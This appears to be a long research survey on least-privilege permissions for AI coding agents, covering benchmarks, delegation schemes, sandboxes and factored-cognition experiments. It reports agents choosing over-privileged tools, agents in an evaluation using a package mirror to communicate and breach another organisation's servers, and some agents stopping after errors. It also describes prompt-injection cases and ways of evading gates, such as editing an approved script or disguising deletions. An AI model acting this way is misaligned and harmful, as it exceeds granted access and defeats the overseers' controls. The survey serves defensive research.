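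Writing the list is harder. AuthBench, a benchmark from *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026), tests whether models can set a task's limits before it runs, including what an agent may read, write and execute. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports that frontier models both left out access that tasks needed and granted access that they did not. Telling such a model to be stricter could therefore reduce unneeded access but leave out more of what a task needs. Xu notes that AuthBench also accounts for how the right grant depends on the agent's approach. A worker could add the severity levels with an editor or with a short script, and only the script needs permission to run commands.

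Agents also have to use their privileges sparingly if the harness leaves them a choice. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three with more privilege. Any of the six can finish the task, but the ordinary ones fail at first with temporary errors. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. An ordinary tool does this through the personnel system, with its usual checks, while a stronger tool skips those checks by writing directly to the database. Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if, within five turns, the agent used a stronger tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

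In ToolPrivBench, six of the eleven models chose a stronger tool than they needed in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Temporary errors made this much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but did so after trying one ordinary tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. A refusal from a harness might have the same effect as a temporary error, though ToolPrivBench does not test this. If so, narrowing some tools while leaving stronger ones available could push agents towards the stronger ones.

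Labelling the tools is an easy remedy. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. They labelled each tool with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tried instructing the models to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level after an error. The results for Qwen3.5-397B show the general pattern.

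| What the model received | Used a stronger tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a stronger tool at any point | Finished without a stronger tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the rate on Yang and colleagues' measure, but mostly because the model tried all three ordinary tools before using a stronger one. Every ordinary tool worked on the second call, so the model could have avoided the stronger tools by retrying. Labels about response times did not reduce the rate for any model, so the information about privilege mattered, not just the extra text.

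Avoiding stronger tools can also keep an agent from finishing its tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a stronger tool, but it finished only 19.9 percent of the tasks when it had neither labels nor the instruction. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, received three errors, and reported that it could not continue.

### Ways to derive a grant

In *Progent* (2025), a language model writes the grant from the user's request. It removes irrelevant tools and sets conditions on the arguments of the others, and ordinary software then checks every call. In simplified notation, the rules for the billing worker might be:

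```
allow read_file  if path == "src/billing.py"
allow edit_file  if path == "src/billing.py"
forbid everything else
```

The request often lacks a detail that the rules need. For example, the new rent may appear only in the landlord's notice. Progent therefore lets the model revise the rules after a tool returns a result. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that injected text in such a result could lead the model to loosen the rules.

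Vague requests also make rules hard to write. To write rules for the tidying request that Qu and colleagues used, a model would have to know which files were junk. Three of the four agent products they tested got that wrong and deleted a backup of credentials.

MiniScope (2025) starts from a planned series of calls. As Xu describes it, MiniScope arranges the permissions of ten applications in a hierarchy, with one permission below another if it allows only part of what the other does. Each permission has a weight, and an optimisation program finds the set with the lowest total weight that covers the plan. The user then approves the result. If several minimal sets cover the plan, the weights determine which one the program picks. Xu recommends showing the user the alternatives, because choosing between them means deciding which risk to accept. Like CaMeL, MiniScope needs the list of calls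 in advance, so it suits the logging edits better than a bug hunt.

A more direct method is to take a permission away and see whether the task still works. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, used it to check the instruction files that many repositories keep for coding agents. In their example, a developer asks for a function to have a new name, and the instruction file tells the agent to upload an archive to a stranger's server first. The upload requires three permissions: reading the archive, running a transfer program and connecting to the server. Aletheia runs the task once with all three permissions and once without each of them, restoring the project every time. A permission *p* is unnecessary for the task if

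1. the result passes the project's tests when the agent has every permission,
2. it also passes when the agent lacks *p*, and
3. removing *p* really reduces what the agent can do.

The third condition is there because permissions overlap. Removing permission to read one file has no effect if the agent can still read the whole folder.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in a test collection and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a file took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average. The evaluation used a single renaming task, so it is weak evidence about jobs with more varied needs. A failed run does not prove that a permission is necessary, since the agent may have failed for some other reason.

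Testing permissions individually also doesn't establish a minimal grant. Shi and colleagues give the example of two editing tools that can each do the job. The task succeeds if either tool is removed but fails if both are. Checking every combination of *n* permissions would take 2ⁿ runs, or 1,024 for ten permissions, compared with 11 for Aletheia's method.

Removing permissions one at a time, and restoring each only if the task fails without it, also takes 11 runs. It produces a minimal grant if the runs are reliable and extra privilege never makes the agent fail. The order of removal determines which editing tool remains. This approach would suit the logging example, because a team could test a grant on a few typical files and reuse the pattern for hundreds of others.

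Another approach is to start with little and let the agent ask for more. Parkinson and colleagues call this elastic least privilege in the same proposal that introduced authority-time. An agent has a small permanent grant and can borrow further privileges for a limited time, up to a boundary its owner has set. Each loan uses up a budget at a rate that depends on what the agent holds:

cost per minute = *s* × (sum of the weights of the borrowed privileges)

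Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. The multiplier *s* depends on how many of three things the session has involved: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. It is 1.5 for one and 3 for two. The software that issues privileges refuses any request that would add the third, whatever budget remains.

In the proposal's worked example, an agent that has already been exposed to untrusted bug reports has to repair a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Adding write access brings in a second element of the forbidden combination, which raises the rate to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute. An agent that reads for six minutes, writes for six and then gives both privileges back uses 93 units, including a small penalty for repeated requests. Borrowing both privileges for 20 minutes at the start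 would use 240.

This method requires knowing in advance only the most privilege a step could ever need, not when the step will need to write. But the example is an illustrative simulation, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether agents would respond to the prices.

Training can also make a model use less privilege. Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 1,500 tasks that involved commands and other tools. Each task had a limit on six kinds of risk, including writing, running code and reading secrets, and the model earned less reward when it exceeded the limit. In the best of three training runs, the share of attempts on 500 new tasks that succeeded within the limits rose from 64.4 to 98.5 percent. On a smaller set of tasks, the best run scored 97.6 percent and the other two about 86.

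The improvement did not carry over to ToolPrivBench, where the trained model was over-privileged in 45.0 percent of scenarios, compared with 45.2 percent before training. A further 400 training tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, reduced this to 38.1 percent. This kind of training also requires a sufficient privilege limit for every training task, so somebody has to work out how much privilege each task needs before training.

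### What defences leave open

Sharma and colleagues applied their leakage measure to five defences, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the rules or judging the calls. Permission Assistant and Claude Code's auto mode use a model to judge each call. In AC4A, a model writes the rules once per task. The last column compares the share of harmless tasks an agent completed with and without the defence.

| Defence | Leakage | Required calls allowed | Change in tasks completed |
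|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 0.0 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code auto mode | 30.1% | not measured | −3.4 points |

All five left less open than a list of tool names, but far more than the list with exact arguments. The first four differ too little to rank on leakage, since AC4A's score alone ranged from 9.6 to 13.6 percent in three runs on identical input. Most of the labels for needed and unneeded calls also come from Sharma and colleagues' own rules, because AgentDojo's checks could confirm only 27 percent of them.

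The differences in completed tasks are much larger and don't correspond to differences in leakage. Progent and AC4A left similar amounts of privilege open, but Progent had no net effect on the number of tasks completed, while AC4A reduced it by more than a third of all tasks. A defence that blocks useful work therefore does not necessarily restrict privilege tightly.

Revising the rules during the task reduced leakage considerably. When Sharma and colleagues stopped Progent from updating its initial rules, leakage rose from 10.3 to 16.1 percent, while the share of required calls that Progent allowed hardly changed. The first tool results showed which file or payment the task concerned, so the model could exclude the others. This is evidence against a strict reading of the second premise. A model can work out part of the grant from the request, but it can only do some of the narrowing once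 the step is under way.

### The price of granting too little

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how restrictions affect task failures and spending. In their Boundary-Bench, they ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, at three levels of privilege. At the first level, the agent had administrator rights, an open network and a writable file system. The second level removed only the administrator rights. The third also limited the network to a list of approved sites and made most of the file system read-only.

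At the strictest level, every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 (Claude Sonnet 5). The average cost per task rose for every agent, by between 16.0 and 167.3 percent. Grok 4.5 had the largest increase, while Claude Sonnet 5's cost rose by only 21.4 percent.

Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest rules. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5 percent to 66.9 percent without administrator rights and to 65.1 percent with all the restrictions, so most of the loss came from removing administrator rights. The agents more often ran out of time or produced a wrong solution than gave up early. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of one agent on two tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code. On one of those tasks, the success rate stayed at about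 84 percent, but the typical cost of a run almost tripled.

These figures probably overstate how much privileges tailored to a particular step would hinder an agent. Every task had the same restrictions, and Davidovich and colleagues deliberately did not add sites that individual tasks needed. They also did not tell the agents about the restrictions, so the agents discovered them through errors. An agent that knew its limits might waste less effort on blocked routes.

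The losses were also concentrated in tasks that a team could have identified beforehand. Davidovich and colleagues replayed each task's reference solution under the strictest rules. It still worked in 50 tasks, and the agents' success rate on those fell only from 73.8 to 71.8 percent. The success rate fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent on another 32 tasks, where the reference solution failed but a different one was possible.

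A team making the logging change could run the same kind of check by completing one file by hand under the proposed grant. The edit should succeed, since it needs no administrator rights or network access. Running the project's tests is more likely to fail, because they may need to download packages or write temporary files outside the repository.

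## Passing permissions down without letting them add up

Limiting a grant to one file does little good if the worker can widen it, or if 400 such grants together give access to the whole repository. The third premise of the argument for splitting is that neither happens. The usual safeguard is attenuation, the rule that a grant passed on cannot be wider than the grant it came from.

### Grants that only shrink

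Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, turned this rule into conditions that software can check. Each grant in their system names its holder and sets five limits:

- *p*, the purpose of the work
- *L*, the labels of the data the holder may handle, such as "confidential contract text"
- *O*, the operations it may carry out
- *S*, the destinations it may send data to
- *d*, the number of further levels of workers that may receive part of the grant

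When an agent asks to create a worker, a monitor outside the model compares the requested grant with the agent's own. With a prime marking the worker's grant, the monitor agrees only if all of these hold:

*p*′ is *p* or a part of *p*

*L*′ ⊆ *L*, *O*′ ⊆ *O*, *S*′ ⊆ *S*

*d*′ < *d*

Each set of permissions contains the next one down, so the limits hold for a chain of any length. A worker five levels below the user cannot send data anywhere the user did not allow.

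In the paper's example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator hands the formatting to a worker.

| | Orchestrator | Formatting worker |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the summary |
| Data | Confidential clauses | Confidential clauses |
| Operations | Read, transform, send, delegate | Transform, send |
| Destinations | The user, internal systems | The user |

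Suppose the contract contains a planted instruction to send the restrictive clauses to an outside web address. The orchestrator obeys and requests a formatting worker that may also send to that address. The orchestrator is not allowed to send there itself, so the monitor rejects the request before the worker is created. If the orchestrator instead creates a worker without that permission and the worker obeys the instruction, the monitor blocks the upload but still lets the summary go to the user.

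When a job is cancelled, the monitor revokes the orchestrator's grant and every grant derived from it, so a worker still waiting in a queue cannot start later and send its results.

Tran-Truong and colleagues gave two small open models 45 injected workflows each. One model proposed the attacker's action 42 times and the other 44 times, and the monitor stopped every attempt. The test's design nearly guaranteed this result, because every attack either exceeded its grant or relied on a cancelled one. A longer, more informative test let agents exchange messages and try again after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without the monitor and in 9 with it. All nine leaks went through public code-review comments, which the worker was supposed to write. The monitor checks where data goes and how it is labelled, but not what the text contains, so it cannot distinguish a comment containing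 a secret from any other. In another test, a filter that searched for the secret itself stopped every leak, but the agents then completed only 20 percent of their legitimate tasks.

Data leaked no more often with a plain list of allowed destinations than with DelegateGuard. The grants helped in two other situations, when a worker acted after its job had ended and when it sent the wrong data to an allowed destination. DelegateGuard stopped all ten attempts of these two kinds, while the list stopped none. Attenuation also cannot fix a bad first grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one convenient outside address to the first grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

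DelegateGuard keeps every grant in a central table. Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014 for cloud services, build the rule into the token itself, so a holder can narrow a grant without contacting the issuer. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions and a signature. The service computes the first signature with a secret key *k*, and each added restriction produces a new signature that uses the old one as its key:

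*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "only src/billing.py")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "only until 14:05")

HMAC is a standard function that turns a key and a text into a short code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. An orchestrator that holds *s*₁ can add the time limit, compute *s*₂ and give the worker only the new token. The worker can add more restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove the time limit without *s*₁, which it never received. The service holds *k*, so it can recompute the chain and check that nobody has dropped a restriction.

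Macaroons are convenient, but a basic one works for anyone who gets hold of it, and it stays valid until it expires unless the service keeps a list of cancelled tokens. DelegateGuard ties each grant to a named holder and can cancel it immediately.

The OAuth tokens that many services use today work less well for chains of agents. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that a token's contents stay fixed after a service issues it, so a coding agent that passes part of its job to a ticketing agent would need several nested tokens. An OAuth extension can record who acted for whom, but *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) notes that this record does not narrow the permissions passed down the chain.

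Even a system built around attenuation can break the simple form of the rule. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) wrote a harness in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about the code. The harness refuses any request for a worker whose grant exceeds its parent's, but it also gives each worker access to the parent's own branches in the version-control system, which the parent's stored grant does not list. Workers one level down therefore exceed the stored grant at the top, and the version of the rule they proved has to add those branches.

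### Limits in the prompt and limits outside the model

A narrower grant does not restrict the worker if it exists only as a sentence in the worker's instructions. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared putting a rule about protected data fields in the prompt with enforcing it in software. The fields reached the model in all 105 cases when the rule was in the prompt, and in none when software applied it to the tool calls and their results. However, the software covered only the fields someone had named, and values elsewhere in the data got through in all seven tests.

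Lee and Lee also cite a study of agents that called tools without authorisation. The rate was 48.5 to 68.5 percent when the rules were in the prompt and 4 to 37 percent when the prompt listed the allowed tools. It was zero when a filter hid the other tools from the agent.

Hiding tools is not enough if the agent needs a shell, because a shell offers many ways to do the same damage. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, borrows a rule from accounting, that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. Four roles share the work:

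1. A planner drafts the action.
2. A policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a human. The gate is a program with 17 rules and contains no model, so an agent cannot talk it round.
3. An executor carries out only what the gate has approved.
4. An auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

An approval covers the exact bytes of a script and can be used only once. Jing added both conditions after tests of an earlier version, in which an agent could get approval for a harmless script, change its contents and then run it. Two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file.

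The benchmark has 313 cases, including ordinary work, openly dangerous commands, disguised attacks and deliberate faults in the system. A disguised attack might refer to a protected file by a shortened name, or delete it through Python instead of a shell command. The table gives the success rate for the 117 disguised attacks that could run.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
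| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| The four roles | 30.8% |
| The four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox stops writes outside a chosen folder, whatever command attempts them. It blocked three quarters of the attacks that had passed the gate. A gate that reads commands has to recognise every way of disguising a harmful one, while the operating system checks the file that the command finally tries to change.

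The full system wrongly refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1 percent. All six refusals happened because the sandbox blocked work in places where the gate allowed it, so a better configuration could probably avoid most of them.

The 7.7 percent comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. Jing reran some of the attacks on the real sandbox, and of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 (7.6 percent) took effect. The similar rates give only limited support for the model, because the five successful attacks were not the five that the model had predicted. One of them deleted a file outside the permitted folder, on a different disk volume, where the sandbox did not block deletions.

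Jing also tested a prompt alone, instructing three models to require approval before anything dangerous. By Jing's count, they permitted 78.1 percent of dangerous operations. That count treats a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an unattended agent would approve its own request. A model that asked for approval as instructed still failed, so the figure is weak evidence that the models disobeyed. Their inconsistency is stronger evidence against relying on them. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of the time, even with the models' randomness setting at zero.

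These results are good evidence that software can hold one agent to its limits. Jing did not study agents that work together, whose narrow grants can add up to broad access.

### Two harmless privileges

The third premise already mentioned the simplest case, in which one worker reads a secret and passes it to another that can send it out. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, call this permission laundering. Their remedy attaches permissions to the data as well as to the agents. Each piece of data *x* carries a set *B*(*x*) of the places it may still go. When a tool *t* combines several pieces into a result *y*, the result may go only where all of them could:

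*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

Pass(*t*) is an upper limit on where the results of tool *t* may go. In one example, an agent summarises a salary spreadsheet together with public pay figures and emails the summary. If the salaries may go only to the user's screen, the same limit applies to the summary, and a proxy between the agent and its tools blocks the email.

The proxy cannot determine which parts of a model's context influenced its output, so it restricts every output as tightly as the most restricted things the model has read. On a set of difficult harmless tasks, this caused false alarms in 45 percent of cases. Clearing the restrictions between tasks reduced the rate to 20 percent. Splitting a job helps because a new worker that has never seen the salaries can send mail without triggering an alarm.

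Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks. ChainCaps reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from between 25.2 and 67.8 percent, depending on the model, to between 0 and 4.8 percent, and the agents still completed 96 to 100 percent of the harmless tasks. The proxy relies on a written description of what each tool reads and where it can send data. In a separate test, it blocked every attack when given expert descriptions, but with naively written ones it blocked only 27.3 percent and let the agents complete only half of the harmless tasks. Jiang and colleagues consider these descriptions the main obstacle to using ChainCaps.

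Muruaga's system forbids combinations of actions instead of following the data. A grant lists the resources *R*, actions *A* and classes of data *D* that it allows, and the pairs of actions *X* that it forbids. Combining an orchestrator's grant with the limits of a worker's role gives

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

so permissions shrink down the chain while prohibitions accumulate. If *X* pairs reading private data with sending data outside, a read by one worker stops the others from sending for the rest of the session. The system has to check requests one at a time, or two parallel workers could slip a read and a send past it together.

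This approach blocked all 544 attempts at data theft in the InjecAgent benchmark. When Muruaga left one pair off the list, 39.9 percent of the attempts succeeded. An attacker can also read private data in one session and send it in the next, because the record resets each session. The rule also hinders legitimate work because it applies even when the outgoing message has nothing to do with the private data. On AgentDojo, the share of user tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve sensitive actions and by 13.9 when nobody could.

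Eisenach and colleagues let text cross between the workers but propose a limit on its length. One agent can read a private project and has no network access. A second agent, the researcher, can search the web and cannot open the project. The first sends the researcher a question that always takes up exactly *k* bytes. Let *S* be the private source code, *M* the question, *E* everything the researcher sends out and *Z* the public material. If the researcher can learn about *S* only through *M*, then

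*I*(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The researcher may request thousands of pages, but it cannot leak more than the question contained.

A 200-byte question can carry 1,600 bits, which is tiny compared with a codebase but enough for six 256-bit encryption keys. The limit therefore protects source code far better than it protects a password. The bound also fails if the agents share a file or can signal through the timing of their messages. L3M does not yet enforce a limit on the channel.

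### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. The folder also held the computer's billing records. A user with no access to those records named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, because it used its own authority on behalf of someone who lacked it.

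The logging job could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the worker on `billing.py` cannot publish code, but a release worker can. An injected comment leads the first worker to leave a note saying that the review is complete and the code is ready to publish, and the release worker acts on it. Neither worker's grant has grown, so every attenuation check passes.

One remedy is to make whoever requests an action supply the permission for it. Hardy's compiler could then have written to the billing file only if the user had permission to. A release worker could likewise use only the permission that came with the request, but the harness would have to enforce this, since a model that holds its own credential may use that instead.

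*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* proposes searching for such routes before any agent runs. The method draws a map with an arrow from agent *U* to agent *V* if *U* can write something that *V* reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It keeps only the arrows between agents whose permissions reach far enough across the organisation to pass a threshold. An agent's effective permissions are then its own plus those of every agent it can reach:

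*E*(*U*) = ⋃ *A*(*V*), over *U* itself and every *V* that *U* can reach

where *A*(*V*) is the set of actions that *V* may take. On such a map, the worker on `billing.py` can reach the permission to publish. The method also flags cases in which one agent approves another's access and the other can influence that decision.

It makes sense to look for shared places where agents can exchange information, as well as direct messages. Lee and Lee recount a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents under evaluation had no direct internet access but could use a package mirror, a local source of software packages. The agents used the mirror to communicate with one another. They then combined previously unknown flaws in the mirror and in another organisation's systems with exposed credentials to reach that organisation's production servers. A map of which agents could write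 to the mirror and read from it might have revealed the channel, though not the unknown flaws.

The map is of limited use for the usual arrangement of one orchestrator and many workers because it errs toward showing too much access. It treats every message link as two-way. If those links meet the threshold, the map shows each worker reaching the orchestrator and, through it, the permissions of all the other workers. A higher threshold removes the excess routes but may also remove the dangerous one. The paper illustrates the method on an invented company and does not test it on working agents.

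L3M treats contact between agents as a privilege. By default, an agent may message the agents below it and those above it in its chain, but not its siblings. Under this default, the worker on `billing.py` could not message the release worker directly, though it could still try to persuade the orchestrator they share.

### What the orchestrator keeps

Attenuation guarantees that the orchestrator holds at least as much as all its workers put together. If every worker's grant *G*ᵢ lies within the orchestrator's grant *G*₀, then

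*G*₁ ∪ *G*₂ ∪ … ∪ *G*ₙ ⊆ *G*₀

In the logging example, an orchestrator that can hand out write access to 400 files can write to all 400 itself. If it keeps that access for the full 400 minutes, its exposure is 160,000 file-minutes, as much as that of the single agent the split was meant to replace. The workers add another 400 file-minutes.

An orchestrator can also spread privileged information without passing on any privilege. It may paste a password into a worker's instructions, perhaps because the tests need one, and the worker then has the password even though its grant never allowed it to open the file containing it. Lee and Lee list this as a problem their design does not solve. DelegateGuard treats messages between agents as labeled data, so in principle it can block the message containing the password. Its prototype, however, relies on the acting agent to state which labels its data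 carries, and a compromised agent can leave one out.

The best remedy is to make the orchestrator a plain program. Eisenach and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts bug reports. A program fetches each report, asks a new worker one question about it, and passes on only "yes", "no" or "unclear". The worker has no access to the project or the network. It serves as Willison's quarantined model, as in the CaMeL-style plan for the logging job.

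An agent can write such a program itself. L3M checks the program before loading it and runs it under the agent's existing grant, so the new code gets no new privileges. The program still has wide access, so a bug in it could do extensive damage, but text in a file cannot redirect it to a different task.

Like any fixed plan, such a program suits the logging edits better than a bug hunt. L3M's programs also cannot yet run builds or wait for outside events, so a model still has to manage longer jobs. If the orchestrator has to be a model, a team could limit it to reading and planning. A separate program would then have to issue the workers' grants, because under attenuation a planner cannot pass on write access it doesn't have.

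### Code that runs later

A worker with permission to edit only `billing.py` may be able to do more than edit that file. When the project's tests load the file, its code runs with the privileges of the test process, which may include network access and credentials. The worker could write code that sends those credentials away without having access to them or the network itself. ChainCaps has trouble with this kind of attack because its proxy detects an agent writing a script but may not detect what the script does later.

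Eisenach and colleagues propose a rule that no party may both write and run the same bytes. The idea comes from a protection for computer memory, in which a region can be writable or executable but not both. A gate between the writer and the runner records a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the exact bytes it has approved. Any later edit changes the hash and cancels the approval. The gate can be a person, another agent or a program.

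For a software build, L3M divides the work into three stages:

1. The fetch stage downloads packages. It has network access but sees only the public list of what to download, not the project's source.
2. The build stage can read the source and has no network access.
3. The run stage executes the finished program without network access. It cannot change the program and can write only to a new, empty folder.

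One agent handles the first two stages and another handles the third. Once a stage has read private source code, no later stage gets network access. If a package is missing, the build fails instead of reconnecting.

However, build scripts, compiler plugins and some language features run code during the build, so an agent that is only allowed to build can still run code it wrote. The build stage therefore needs its own sandbox. Approving exact bytes also proves only that nobody changed them afterwards, so the runner will still execute a malicious line that the reviewer missed.

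The logging job can largely avoid the problem. If the harness lets a worker insert only one of four severity words into an existing call, the worker can't write code of its own. A worker that fixes bugs must write code, so its edits have to go through review and a sandbox.

L3M's evaluation gives some idea of how much tight limits reduce an agent's success rate. Eisenach and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on 37 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. It solved 41.7 percent of the tasks at least once when it had an unreviewed shell, and 27.0 percent when it had no shell and only tools whose effects the harness could undo or had bounded in advance. Claude Code, running the same model with its permission checks switched off, solved 59.5 percent, but part of the gap between it and L3M is probably due to L3M's unpolished prompts and tools.

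Keeping the shell and having a second model review each command increased model calls by about 85 percent without noticeably changing the success rate. These tests measured the effect of restricting one agent's tools, not the effect of dividing writing and running between two agents.

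## Factored cognition: splitting the thinking as well as the permissions

A worker that can open only `billing.py` also has to think about that file largely in isolation. The argument for splitting starts from the premise that a broad job can be divided into smaller steps, and this has to be true of the reasoning as well as the permissions. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, took up this question in the 2010s under the name factored cognition. The term means solving a hard problem through many small pieces of work, each done by someone who sees only a little of the whole.

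Much of the idea comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and from Ought, a non-profit that tested it on human volunteers. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy can do the same, together they have about 2,500 hours of thinking time, although nobody thinks for longer than 15 minutes. People split a question into sub-questions, others with minimal context answer them, and others combine those answers to answer the original question.

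Christiano wanted a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers nobody can easily score. Researchers can record what people do in short, narrow tasks and train a model to imitate them. Many copies of that model can then work together like the assistants in the thought experiment, and a new model can learn to imitate the whole group. Christiano called repeating this cycle Iterated Distillation and Amplification. Each round is meant to produce a more capable system that still shares the intentions of the people first imitated. But if dividing the thinking makes it much worse, developers will have strong reasons to build their systems some other way.

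None of this was about privilege. A worker with little context can still have broad privileges, like the worker in the earlier example, which sees only one file but has an administrator's password.

### Passing a problem along

A person who breaks up a question and answers all the parts will still remember the whole question. Ought therefore planned experiments in which the people answering the parts were isolated from one another.

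In seven one-hour sessions in 2018, groups of seven to ten people worked mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Software called Mosaic showed each participant one small piece of the problem, usually for 90 seconds. The participant could answer it or write sub-questions for others. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, and the groups finished only a few. Ought thought they could have solved many more with extra time. It also concluded that the time limit had made people frantic, and that limiting how many characters they could read and write would be a better way to keep pieces small.

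Another experiment, Relay, split the work by time instead of by sub-question. Volunteers took ten-minute turns at mathematical programming problems from Project Euler that would take one volunteer 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each player passed their code and notes to someone who had not seen the earlier work. In 281 turns, or about 47 hours, players attempted 40 problems and solved four.

That result is poor, but it is weak evidence about how well such work can be divided, because many problems got only a few turns, some players could not have solved them alone either, and nobody ran a proper comparison with people working by themselves. The players' difficulties are more informative. Some spent their whole turn reading a ten-page document that recorded everything their predecessors had tried but not what to do next. In the longest chain, 41 players worked on one problem, and a mistake in a single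 line of code remained at the end. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the puzzle and the program within ten minutes.

Players made the most progress when somebody left them a self-contained task. One puzzle needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, and a player could write that without knowing anything about the puzzle. Ought found that it also helped to restate the problem more simply, write tests for the parts, and mark which tasks were ready to start. All of this preparation takes time away from solving the problem.

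The logging edits are like the prime-number check, since most of them can be understood without the rest of the repository. Someone looking for the cause of a rare test failure is in a position more like the forty-first player's.

### From producing answers to checking them

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers in pieces and asked them to evaluate answers in pieces instead. Ought gave four reasons:

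- Experts and trained models can already produce good answers to many questions, so there is no need to reproduce their work through tiny steps.
- Checking is often easier than producing, as with a completed Sudoku.
- Producing an answer to any interesting question took an enormous number of sub-questions.
- Examples of good work don't show how to score a model that cannot copy them exactly, whereas a judgement between two answers does provide a score.

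In the new experiments, a judge had to decide which of two experts was right about a music review. Both experts had read the review, but one was trying to mislead the judge, who could read at most 650 characters. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question produced two more competing answers, which went to a new judge.

These trees of questions grew too large as well. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Participants also made enough careless mistakes that Ought began giving the same piece to several people and combining their answers.

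Ought (2020) reported a more controlled version in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from sub-claims supported by short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four people judged every step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

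| What the argument contained | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, sub-claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who never saw the review could therefore catch many bad arguments, but they also rejected more than half of the good ones. The figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the passing marks after seeing the data. With a less favourable choice, the longest arguments led to the right verdict only 59 percent of the time. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the results do not show that sub-claims worked better than quotations alone.

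The mistakes show why some evidence is hard to cut up. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which fits teenagers well enough. The reviewer actually meant immature adults, but the clues to that were spread across the review, and no short quotation could correct the impression. In Ought's notation, with *S* for the claim, *q* for the quotation and *t* for the full text, many such claims had

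*P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6 but *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

Judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing. This contributed to eight of the nine false claims that got through under one setting.

The failed connection in the logging example poses the same problem. Nothing in the lines around the `log` call indicates that a worker should check another file for a retry.

### The arithmetic of long chains

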